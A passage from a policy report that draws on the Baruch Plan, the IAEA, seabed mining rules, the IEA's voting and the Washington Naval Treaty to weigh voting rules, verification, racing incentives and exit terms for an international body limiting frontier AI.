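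The order of the steps was at least as important. Baruch's plan would have started with a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know how much uranium it had or how far its scientists had got. Under the plan, it would have had to reveal both before the United States gave up anything important. If the talks then broke down, the United States would still have its bombs and would also have a good idea of where the Soviet mines were.

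The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Whether a different text could have succeeded

Dropping the clause on the veto would have been the easiest change, and it would have removed the most prominent dispute. The more important disputes, over ownership and over foreign inspectors living in the Soviet Union, would have remained. Soviet negotiators accepted only periodic inspections of plants that a government had declared.

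The United States could instead have offered to stop making bombs on the day the uranium survey began, which would have answered Wallace's criticism. But it had sent most of its army home and relied on the bomb to balance the much larger Soviet forces in Europe. Truman told Baruch not to give up the weapon until the rest of the world could no longer arm. Congress would probably have rejected the offer even if Truman had made it.

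A third possibility was a smaller treaty with inspectors but no international ownership. Cables in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council. This is the best evidence that agreement was possible, but it is weak. Stalin's diplomats had just told him that the Americans were gaining an advantage in the debate because the Soviet plan had no controls, so he may only have wanted a better argument.

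Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Such a late recollection proves little by itself, but it fits what Stalin did at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of equal strength. They also argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it what to bomb, a problem that no drafting could solve.

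A better text might have kept the talks going longer, but it is hard to find one that both the United States and the Soviet Union would have signed in 1946. The United States and China are closer to equal in AI than those two countries were in atomic weapons, which removes one of these obstacles, but inspections that reveal too much are still a problem.

### The agency that governments built instead

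After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, an international monopoly was no longer a serious possibility. In 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. Most countries must accept its inspections because they joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

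The agency's inspectors work mainly as accountants. At each declared plant they compare the operator's records with their own measurements:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and surprise visits. The consultants of 1946 had predicted this difficulty with large plants.

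They were also right about undeclared work. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the agency had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

The IAEA has no say over who may invest. A country can build an enrichment plant without its permission, as Brazil and Japan have, as long as it declares the plant and admits inspectors. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can cut off the agency's help and report the country to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies. Almost all that remains of the idea of international ownership is a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, about enough for one large reactor.

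Even so, the consultants were too pessimistic in thinking that no inspection system could contain the technology. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Inspection helped to limit the spread, although American security guarantees and limits on exports also persuaded countries to do without the bomb.

The IAEA achieved this without restraining the leaders. The treaty let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, and they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose. The consultants' main argument was about inspections between rivals in a race, which the agency has never had to try. An AI agency modelled on it would probably work best with countries that had already decided not to compete at the frontier.

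### Limits on seabed mining in the 1982 convention

Potato-sized rocks rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on parts of the deep ocean floor, outside any country's waters. In the 1970s companies expected to mine them soon, and developing countries did not want the profits to go only to the few states with the technology. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 declared these minerals the common heritage of mankind and put them under an International Seabed Authority. No one could mine them without a contract from the Authority.

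The convention also limited how much nickel seabed miners could produce, to protect countries with mines on land. The limit would have applied for 25 years, starting five years before the first commercial mining:

ceiling = (C₁ − C₀) + 0.6 × (C₂ − C₁)

C is the world's yearly nickel consumption on its long-term trend. C₀ is the figure for the year before the 25 years begin, C₁ for the year before the first commercial mining, and C₂ for the year in which a miner wants to produce. If these were 700,000, 800,000 and 1,000,000 tonnes, all seabed miners together could produce

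100,000 + 0.6 × 200,000 = 220,000 tonnes

One proposed formula for seabed mining would have reserved at least 40% of the growth in demand for mines on land after seabed mining began. A treaty could similarly limit compute to a share of growth rather than a fixed number, so that the limit would not need constant revision. Nobody knows how well such a formula would work, because governments dropped this one before anyone mined the seabed.

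The Authority would have had its own mining company, the Enterprise. A company that wanted a contract had to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The company also had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it elsewhere. Member governments would finance the Enterprise's first mine with interest-free loans and guarantees.

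Ronald Reagan refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention. He objected to its ceiling on seabed production, its technology-transfer rule, and a clause that let three-quarters of the members change the mining rules for everyone after a review. Britain and West Germany also stayed out. The United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, and several of its allies had similar laws.

### How the 1994 agreement rewrote it

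By late 1993 sixty states had ratified the convention, enough for it to take effect a year later. Almost all of them were developing countries. The Authority would have opened with few members able to pay for it and hardly any with companies able to mine. The UN secretary-general had started talks with the industrial states in 1990, and these led to an agreement in July 1994 that changed most of what they disliked:

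| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Ceiling on nickel for 25 years | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| The Enterprise | Members fund its first mine | It must start with joint ventures, and members owe it no money |
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or gets it through joint ventures |
| Changing the rules | Three-quarters of members, after a review | No such review, and the Authority's council must agree first |
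| Areas reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries | Half of each applicant's area | Unchanged |

The industrial states gained leverage by staying out, but they were also lucky with the timing. Metal prices had fallen and seabed mining looked decades away, so developing countries gave up profits they no longer expected soon. Communism had collapsed in Europe, and many governments that once favoured state planning now preferred markets. The agreement lists "market-oriented approaches" among the reasons for the changes.

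Britain, Germany and Japan then joined. The United States has not, although the other members changed the rules largely to satisfy it. It signed the agreement in July 1994, but the Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to block the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs.

### American licences since April 2025

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up licences for seabed mining, including in international waters. The order relies on the 1980 law and bypasses the Authority. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days through its American subsidiary. At the time, its other subsidiaries, sponsored by the small Pacific states of Nauru and Tonga, held exploration contracts from the Authority.

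Others followed. In *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, Alberts and Alegría found that American applications and licences in the main mining zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, now cover about half as much seabed as the Authority has designated for mining. Most of the applications came within a year and a half, while the Authority has been issuing exploration licences for 25 years. Some of the American claims overlap with areas the Authority has already given to contractors or reserved for developing countries. The reserved areas were the one major concession to poorer states that survived the 1994 agreement.

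The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, which a country must exercise with reasonable regard for others. In June 2026 it found an application from another firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., in "substantial compliance" with the law, which is an early step. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports the company's announcement of the finding. NOAA later certified The Metals Company's application to explore, the first such certification since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had not let the public see the relevant documents. The Center for Biological Diversity (2026) gives their side in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration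 Permit*.

In early November The Metals Company was still waiting for both its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit. It expected NOAA to decide on both by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). That may be optimistic, because a senior NOAA official told an industry conference only that the first commercial permit would come within 12 months (reported by the commentator amandavandyke in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*). The US government is also preparing to lease seabed inside American waters, where it needs no international permission. The governor of American Samoa opposes mining there as premature (Legal 500, *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order*, 2026).

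The other members have mostly responded with statements. China called the order a violation of international law. In July 2025 the Authority's council asked its legal and technical experts to examine whether contractors that had turned to the United States were breaking their contracts. Forty-six countries have called for a slowdown in seabed mining, but their reasons are the environment and the lack of finished rules, so they would also object to a mine that the Authority approved.

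The Authority can punish a contractor by taking away its contract, but it has no power over the American government. The convention does provide one potentially serious sanction, because its members must not recognise rights to seabed minerals that anyone acquires outside it. If they applied this strictly, their refineries would have to refuse minerals mined under such rights. That could hurt the United States, which refines almost no nickel itself. It is uncertain whether Japan or Indonesia would refuse a cargo, and nobody will find out soon, since no one has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

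### Whether the leading state lost more by joining or by staying out

In the atomic case, the United States would have given up a monopoly that was not going to last. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the talks might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Without the plan, the Soviet Union had a bomb a little over three years after Baruch's speech. An arms race followed, from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. If the Soviet Union had kept its word, the United States would almost certainly have been safer inside the plan. If it had cheated, the United States would have faced a much larger army without its main weapon. American officials feared the second outcome more, which was not foolish given what Stalin was doing.

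The United States has so far lost very little by staying out of the International Seabed Authority. It avoided the production ceiling, and its absence helped to get the ceiling abolished. It has no vote on the mining rules, and its companies have had trouble raising money without rights that other countries recognise. But they could get around this, as the American defence company Lockheed Martin did by obtaining exploration contracts from the Authority through a British subsidiary. The country's losses have been small mainly because there was no mining income to lose. If mining becomes profitable, both secure rights and the freedom to ignore the Authority will be worth more.

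Frontier AI differs from both cases because it already earns a great deal of money. The leading state would lose sales and have idle data centres as soon as it joined, while the harm from staying out would come later, if at all. Its lead may also be short, as the American nuclear lead was in 1946. But a government that expects to lose its lead soon may decide to use it while it can, as Truman's did when it kept building bombs during the talks.

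The members of the Seabed Authority made their concessions in 1994, before the United States had ratified anything, and could not take them back when the Senate failed to act. The deal was still reasonable because they gained Britain, Germany and Japan as members. An AI treaty could avoid the mistake of conceding too early by making each special term for a leading state take effect only when that state ratifies.

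## Deciding who votes and why leading states would join

A leading state would want to know who could outvote it before it joined an AI body. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have lost its veto over punishment. The founders of an AI body could choose from five main decision rules:

| Rule | Who can block action | Who has to accept decisions they oppose |
|---|---|---|
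| Unanimity | Any member | Nobody |
| Two-state council | The United States or China | Every other state, without a vote |
| Majority, with vetoes for some | Any veto holder, or enough members to deny a majority | Members without a veto |
| Weighted votes | Any group with enough votes, or possibly one large state | Any member too small to block alone |
| Decisions that stand unless overturned | Only a large majority | Any member, including the largest |

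If the United States and China both held vetoes, neither could be bound against its will under the first three rules, which include the council that Scher and colleagues propose. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, modeled on Intelsat, which created the first global satellite network. The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions. This arrangement is easier for the United States to accept but gives the other members little protection.

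Weighted votes can bind a large state if its share is small enough. A rule can also start a measure automatically when a stated event occurs, so that opponents have to find the votes to stop it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) combines weighted votes with an automatic start.

### The voting rules of the International Energy Agency

Oil-importing states founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974. They could not respond together to the Arab oil embargo a year earlier because the OECD needed every member's agreement. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (Likumi.lv text, as amended in 2022) gives each of thirty states three votes and divides another 100 among them by oil consumption. The United States has 45 of the 190 votes, Japan 17 and Luxembourg three.

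An ordinary decision needs 60% of all votes, which is 114, and half of the basic votes cast, so the United States can neither pass nor block one alone. A majority can apply obligations already in the treaty, but a new obligation needs unanimity. Members therefore knew when they joined roughly the worst a majority could make them do.

Each member must hold emergency oil stocks, originally 60 days of net imports and now 90, and keep a plan ready for cutting consumption. The treaty sets three triggers for emergency measures:

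- If the group loses oil equal to 7% of its normal consumption, every member must cut consumption by 7% and share what is left.
- If the loss reaches 12%, the cut rises to 10%.
- If a single member loses more than 7%, it bears the first 7% itself and the others cover the rest.

A formula decides who gives oil to whom in a group-wide emergency:

supply right = permitted consumption − required use of reserves

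Suppose the group normally uses 100 million barrels a day and its supply falls to 88 million. Members must cut consumption to 90 million and take the other 2 million from reserves. A country that normally uses 10 million may use 9 million. If its reserve obligation is 15% of the group's, it must draw 300,000 barrels a day from its own reserves, which leaves a supply right of 8.7 million. If it has only 8 million coming in, the others owe it 700,000.

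The treaty has no formal penalties, but the formula assumes that each member has cut its consumption and kept its reserves. A member that hasn't will run short. An AI body that allocated chips could likewise calculate each member's deliveries as if that member had met its obligations.

The IEA's staff, not its governments, decide whether a trigger has been reached. The measures then take effect within 24 days unless governments vote to stop them. Stopping a group-wide measure takes 60% of all votes and the support of 23 of the 30 states, so any eight states can keep it in place. When the emergency is in one country, 27 states must agree to stop the sharing, so any four can keep it going.

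An AI body could divide the 100 extra votes by compute instead. Suppose its thirty members, including China, together held all the world's compute. If the United States had 72%, its share of the compute added since 2022, it would have 75 votes. The other 29 members would have 115, one more than they needed to outvote it. With 78%, its share of new compute in the first half of 2026, the United States would have 81 votes and could block any ordinary decision. The founders would therefore have to cap its votes or accept that it might soon have a veto.

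The United States would find the automatic trigger harder to escape, because even with 81 votes it would need the support of 22 other states to stop a measure. This makes the trigger the strongest of the five rules, and probably the hardest to get through Congress.

### How members used the rules

The oil-sharing system had not been used by 1994, according to the IEA's official history of its first twenty years. The only formal request came from Sweden in May 1979, after the Iranian revolution had disrupted supplies. Sweden's supply loss exceeded 7%, but the IEA's staff had not declared an emergency, so the treaty required a majority vote to start the sharing. Sweden did not have enough support. The staff blamed Sweden's shortage on a hard winter, lower Soviet deliveries, price controls and technical problems. Some oil companies offered to help.

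A year later, the executive director listed events that should not trigger sharing, including strikes and ordinary market fluctuations. The automatic rule therefore still depended on the judgement of officials the governments had appointed. An AI body would have the same problem if its staff had to decide whether a model was dangerous. They would have less room for judgement if the trigger were the number of chips at a site.

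In 1979 members instead agreed to cut demand by 2 million barrels a day, about 5% of consumption. The agreement was not legally binding and set no cuts for individual countries. Prices doubled that year. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) called the 7% trigger arbitrary and said Japan and Germany would probably refuse to share.

The compulsory stocks have been much more useful. IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six joint actions since 1974, the latest in March 2026 during the war in the Middle East. Members then committed 426 million barrels, about 40% from the United States. The decision was unanimous, according to Madhyamam Online's *IEA announces record release of 400 million barrels from emergency oil reserves*. In practice, the IEA makes emergency decisions by consensus, but its members can act quickly because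 they have to keep the oil ready. An AI treaty could likewise require members to register chips and prepare a way to shut down large training runs, well before they agree on when to use it.

Joining the International Energy Agency (IEA) insured the United States against another oil boycott like the one in 1973. In 1981 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the country would have to divert oil to other members in most disruptions but would gain if exporters boycotted it again. A leading state would need a comparable reason to accept limits on AI.

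### When racing stops being the best choice

Suppose two equally strong states each decide whether to race or hold back. A state that races alone gains a lead worth 10, and its rival loses 10. An accident hurts both. The chance of one is 20% if both race, 15% if only one does, and zero if neither does. The table gives one state's expected payoff for two possible costs of an accident:

| | Accident costs 40, rival holds back | Accident costs 40, rival races | Accident costs 100, rival holds back | Accident costs 100, rival races |
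|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −16 | 0 | −25 |
| Race | 4 | −8 | −5 | −20 |

When an accident costs 40, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get −8, though both could have had 0. Holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back when

cost of an accident × chance that joint restraint prevents it > gain from leading

If one state races alone, the chance of an accident is 15%, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will do the same only if an accident would cost it more than about 67. It would hold back while its rival raced only if the cost were more than 200. At a cost of 100, each state will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but will race if it doesn't. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the race to superintelligence is a trust problem of this kind.

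The Chinese and US governments now act as if going without a slowdown would do them little harm. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as fearmongering, and Trump showed no interest in slowing down. But *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) suggests that China may change its mind if its own models start to show signs of catastrophic risk.

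*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a gloomier result because it measures a state's security only by its AI capability relative to its rival's. Under that assumption, a state that pauses alone always loses security, however dangerous the technology is. Some officials may think this way, but a bad enough accident would also damage a state's security.

### The size of the lead and the chance of getting caught

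Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state start ahead. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence. The table uses their formulas for a contest in which the winner takes everything and the stronger state usually wins. It shows how costly a loss of control must be, compared with the value of winning safely, before each state will join a pause that the other keeps:

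| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Cost needed for the leader to pause | Cost needed for the follower to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 3.7 |

A bigger lead makes the leading state more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but it makes the follower less willing. This assumes that the pause leaves the lead intact. Agreement is much harder without trust. If the two states were equally strong, the cost would have to reach 8.9 before either would pause while the other raced.

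Inspections can supply some of the missing trust. Return to the first example, in which an accident costs 40. A state that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices in time. If the other state does notice, it starts racing again and both get −8. It has good reason to do so, since waiting would leave it with −16. If q is the chance of detection, cheating pays less than the 0 from honest restraint when

4 × (1 − q) − 8 × q < 0, so q > 1/3

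*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar answer with different illustrative payoffs: 2.5 for joint restraint, 3.2 for successful cheating, 1.0 when both race, and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

Inspectors also have to find the cheating early enough for the other state to respond. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it progresses mostly by copying the leader's ideas and has fewer left to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

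The time to respond shrinks as both sides add chips. Two years into a pause, the follower could catch up in less than six months. After about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth to either state. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, this would happen after 11 months. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but they suggest that a pause on training would last longer if the body also limited new data centres.

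### Objections and replies

American officials object to any outside authority over their AI companies. The IEA treaty partly answers this objection, because the United States accepted that other members could outvote it on a short list of obligations and kept a veto over new ones. But the treaty only required it to share oil in an emergency, not to give up a technological lead.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that monitoring can show that a state broke a rule but gives states no reason to keep accepting the rule as technology and relative power change. It criticizes Plan A, the US-China consortium described earlier, whose creators see about a 48% chance that it would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. China would want time to catch up, which the US would probably refuse, and China would see a deal that preserved the American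 lead as containment.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies that verification makes cheating less tempting because a cheat would struggle to build a large lead. This addresses cheating well but does not settle how the two states would divide the benefits. The figures from Roussel and colleagues support Friedman, because the leader joins most readily when it keeps its lead, which is when the follower has the least reason to join. The United States could offer relief from chip controls, but only if it feared an accident enough to accept a smaller lead.

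Another critique of Plan A, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes and that China would not let other countries outvote it. One of the plan's authors replied that transparency would improve on the present even if governments settled each dispute as it arose. This may be true, but a government would hesitate to expose its data centres to a rival without knowing how the two would settle disagreements. Numerical triggers like the IEA's would at least settle some questions in advance.

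The same critique warns that the plan's inspection system would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. The author answered that Plan A would spread frontier AI among more companies and countries and could allow much more private use. A commenter objected that the governments in charge could later drop the privacy protections. The danger depends largely on what inspectors need to see, since they can count chips without reading anyone's messages. Forethought would give its project a monopoly and rely on other countries to help keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, but a few votes seem a weak check on a government that has the computers on its own soil.

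Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, suspects that some companies want restraint because it would protect them from newcomers. He supports an international body with minimum safety standards but wants South Korea to speed up in the meantime. His suspicion is reasonable, though not all large companies want restraint, since Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia opposed even a voluntary American scheme. An international body could make its limits less of a barrier to new companies by reserving some training permits for them instead of allotting all permits by past size.

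A democracy might also keep an agreement while its rival cheated, since a free press and independent courts make it harder for a democracy to cheat in secret. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) answers that the United States and China could give auditors full access to their major AI companies now, without waiting for new technology. These audits would not uncover a secret military site.

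The 32% chance of detection makes cheating a bad bet, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the two states in Gan's example would need six times as much monitoring, at over three times the highest price either would pay. A government that demanded near certainty of detection would therefore stay out.

### Whether middle powers could start first

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members admit only AI products that have passed pre-release tests and independent audits. These countries could begin without the United States or China, because each company would have to comply or lose customers. Companies might well accept common tests, since several have already promised outside testing in the Paris Call.

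But market access gives these countries little influence over training, or over models that a company uses only for its own research. The United States could also retaliate by withholding its best models, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

Some middle powers also control essential parts of the chip supply. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that such states could refuse advanced chips to a country that set itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". This could work against a small country that makes no chips, but it would be much riskier against the United States, which protects several of the suppliers.

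*GPS-Bench* (2026) used language models to play 13 governments, companies and other groups in the dispute over chip exports. The players formed 77 coalitions, none of which had members from both the American and Chinese sides, and the states in between joined the Western side. When the rules required each player to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both sides, but none traded the most advanced chips. Simulated governments are weak evidence about real ones, but the result fits the suppliers' dependence on American protection.

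Middle powers could therefore probably found a body for testing and audits, but not one that limited American or Chinese compute. They should not copy the IEA's condition for entering into force, which required at least six states with 60% of the votes. If votes depended partly on compute and the United States had 78% of it, the other members together would have only 57% of the votes, and the treaty could not take effect without the United States.

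## Writing the time limits, exits and emergency clauses

Whatever voting rules an AI body uses, some of its members will eventually want to change its limits, suspend them or leave. The founders have to write the terms for this in advance, and they can draw on a fairly good record of how international bodies end.

### How often international bodies fail

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. The count covers only bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters and regular meetings. Bodies inactive for ten years count as dead. Dijkstra and colleagues (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, cite a similar total from another dataset, 200 of 534. The dead organisations lasted 23 years on average, and about a fifth died within their first decade.

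These figures overstate failure, because 61 of the 218 had a successor and another 40 merged into other bodies. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired, among them the European Coal and Steel Community. Large, important organisations die much less often, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies just 21 such deaths since 1815. Security organisations seem to have the highest death rate, but only if bodies with successors count as survivors. Organisations with many members last longer, perhaps partly because success attracts members. An AI council with only two member countries would be a security body, so neither pattern favours it.

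Many bodies stop achieving anything long before they die. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations that promised free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. Gray estimated how much the members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and any shared border, language or colonial past, and then calculated

gap = actual trade − predicted trade

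Gray classed an organisation as a "zombie" if it still met but its gap was negative. About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. The measure is rough, because a war can reduce trade whatever the organisation does. Some zombies also do useful work in other fields. For example, the West African group ECOWAS achieved little on trade but became an effective peacekeeper.

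Gray attributes much of the difference to staff. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade body, had trouble filling senior posts at its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, as the city became poorer and more violent. An AI body would have to recruit inspectors from the same small pool of engineers as the companies it inspects, and those companies can pay far more. In a later policy brief, Gray compares an organisation's meetings and activities with their past levels. The same method could reveal a decline in an AI body's inspections years before anyone dissolved it.

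Countries leave international organisations less often than news coverage suggests. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, searched news archives and found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. According to Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, these involved 127 countries but only 90 organisations. Governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave come back. Countries are more likely to leave if their power is declining or they want different policies from the other members. Tough enforcement does not make exit more likely, which is encouraging for anyone designing a body with real penalties.

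The return rate is less encouraging for AI. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Ronald Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. UNESCO can survive such absences, but a state that left an AI agreement for two years could train all the models it had promised not to train and then rejoin. The withdrawal data also omit treaties between two states and treaties without a secretariat, including much of nuclear arms control, which is most similar to an AI deal between the United States and China.

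### The default law on leaving a treaty

If a treaty has no exit clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the rules. Under Article 54, a state may leave at any time if all the other parties agree. Without that consent, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give 12 months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN replied that it could do so only if every other party consented, so North Korea is formally still a party.

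Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential reason for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary argued that the collapse of communism in both countries justified abandoning a dam project with Slovakia, but the International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997.

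Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that members might be able to use Article 62 to end an AI treaty if an outsider got a realistic chance of overtaking them. That is doubtful, because Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and people who draft AI treaties already worry about this one.

The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, although it accepts much of the convention as customary law. If a treaty had no exit clause, a powerful government that wanted to leave would probably just stop obeying it. Omitting the clause makes leaving look like a breach, which may deter some governments from leaving but others from joining.

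### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best precedent for limiting expensive strategic equipment is the treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington in February 1922. It mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, which were the costliest weapons of the time. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) sets these ceilings:

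| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the three largest navies to a ratio of 5:5:3 in capital ship tonnage. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, members could not start building new capital ships until November 1931. They had to make most of their surplus ships unfit for war within six months and finish scrapping them within 18. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each government reported the size of its new ships and the dates it began and finished them.

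The governments signed partly because they could not afford the fleets they had planned. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, privately welcomed a chance to scrap his building programme, according to Matthew Costlow of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control. Japan's navy had insisted on 70% of American tonnage but accepted 60%, because it expected to lose a building race with American shipyards. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands. China might similarly accept a smaller share of compute if it gained security in another way. But the budget motive is missing today, because the big AI companies are still raising their spending.

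Much of the competition moved to smaller ships. A navy could build as many cruisers as it liked if each stayed within 10,000 tons and carried guns of no more than 8 inches. Japan built heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships, and they were faster and better armed than the American ones. The powers failed to agree on cruiser limits in 1927 and did not set them until a further treaty in London in 1930. In AI, a limit on chips at large sites would push money toward better algorithms and smaller sites.

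Costlow also argues that the treaty weakened the United States and Britain, which rearmed too slowly in the 1930s and gave Japan a chance to strike. But the United States built fewer ships than the treaty allowed. Costlow attributes this to hopes for further arms control, which the treaty had encouraged, though Congress could still have paid for more ships.

The Washington Naval Treaty was to run until the end of 1936 or until two years after any member gave notice, whichever came later, and would then end for all five members. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Its ambassador, Saito, wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the naval ratios. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none of them would. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State,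 December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), pointed out that the limits would stay in force for two more years and offered to negotiate. Talks opened in London a year later, but Japan walked out after about five weeks.

Governments used the notice period to prepare for a race. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended. Japan began building the Yamato that November, at nearly twice the old weight limit, and the ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan had given notice. A country that left the naval treaty therefore waited years for any advantage in battleships, but a country that left an AI treaty would not necessarily have to wait that long.

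### Fixed term or open-ended

Finke surveyed the exit terms of the Washington treaty, the START, Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) and Non-Proliferation treaties on nuclear weapons, the nuclear ban treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement, and the two ozone agreements. None of these agreements set criteria for ending once its purpose had been achieved. They mainly covered what happens when a state wants to leave before then.

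A fixed term reassures governments that they are not giving up their freedom permanently, but it can end a useful treaty at a bad time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and expired in February 2026. AI developers who expected a treaty to lapse would also spend its last years preparing for that, as Finke notes, and might resume training with far more compute than before.

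Periods that suited battleships are much too long for chips. If chipmakers' quarterly sales of compute keep doubling every nine months, as they do now, they will grow by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 9):

| Period | Length | Growth in quarterly chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that Finke recommends | 4 months | 1.4 times |
| Notice under the Paris climate agreement | 1 year | 2.5 times |
| Notice under the Washington treaty | 2 years | 6 times |
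| Term that Finke recommends | 5 years | 100 times |
| Wait for the Washington treaty's technical review | 8 years | 1,600 times |

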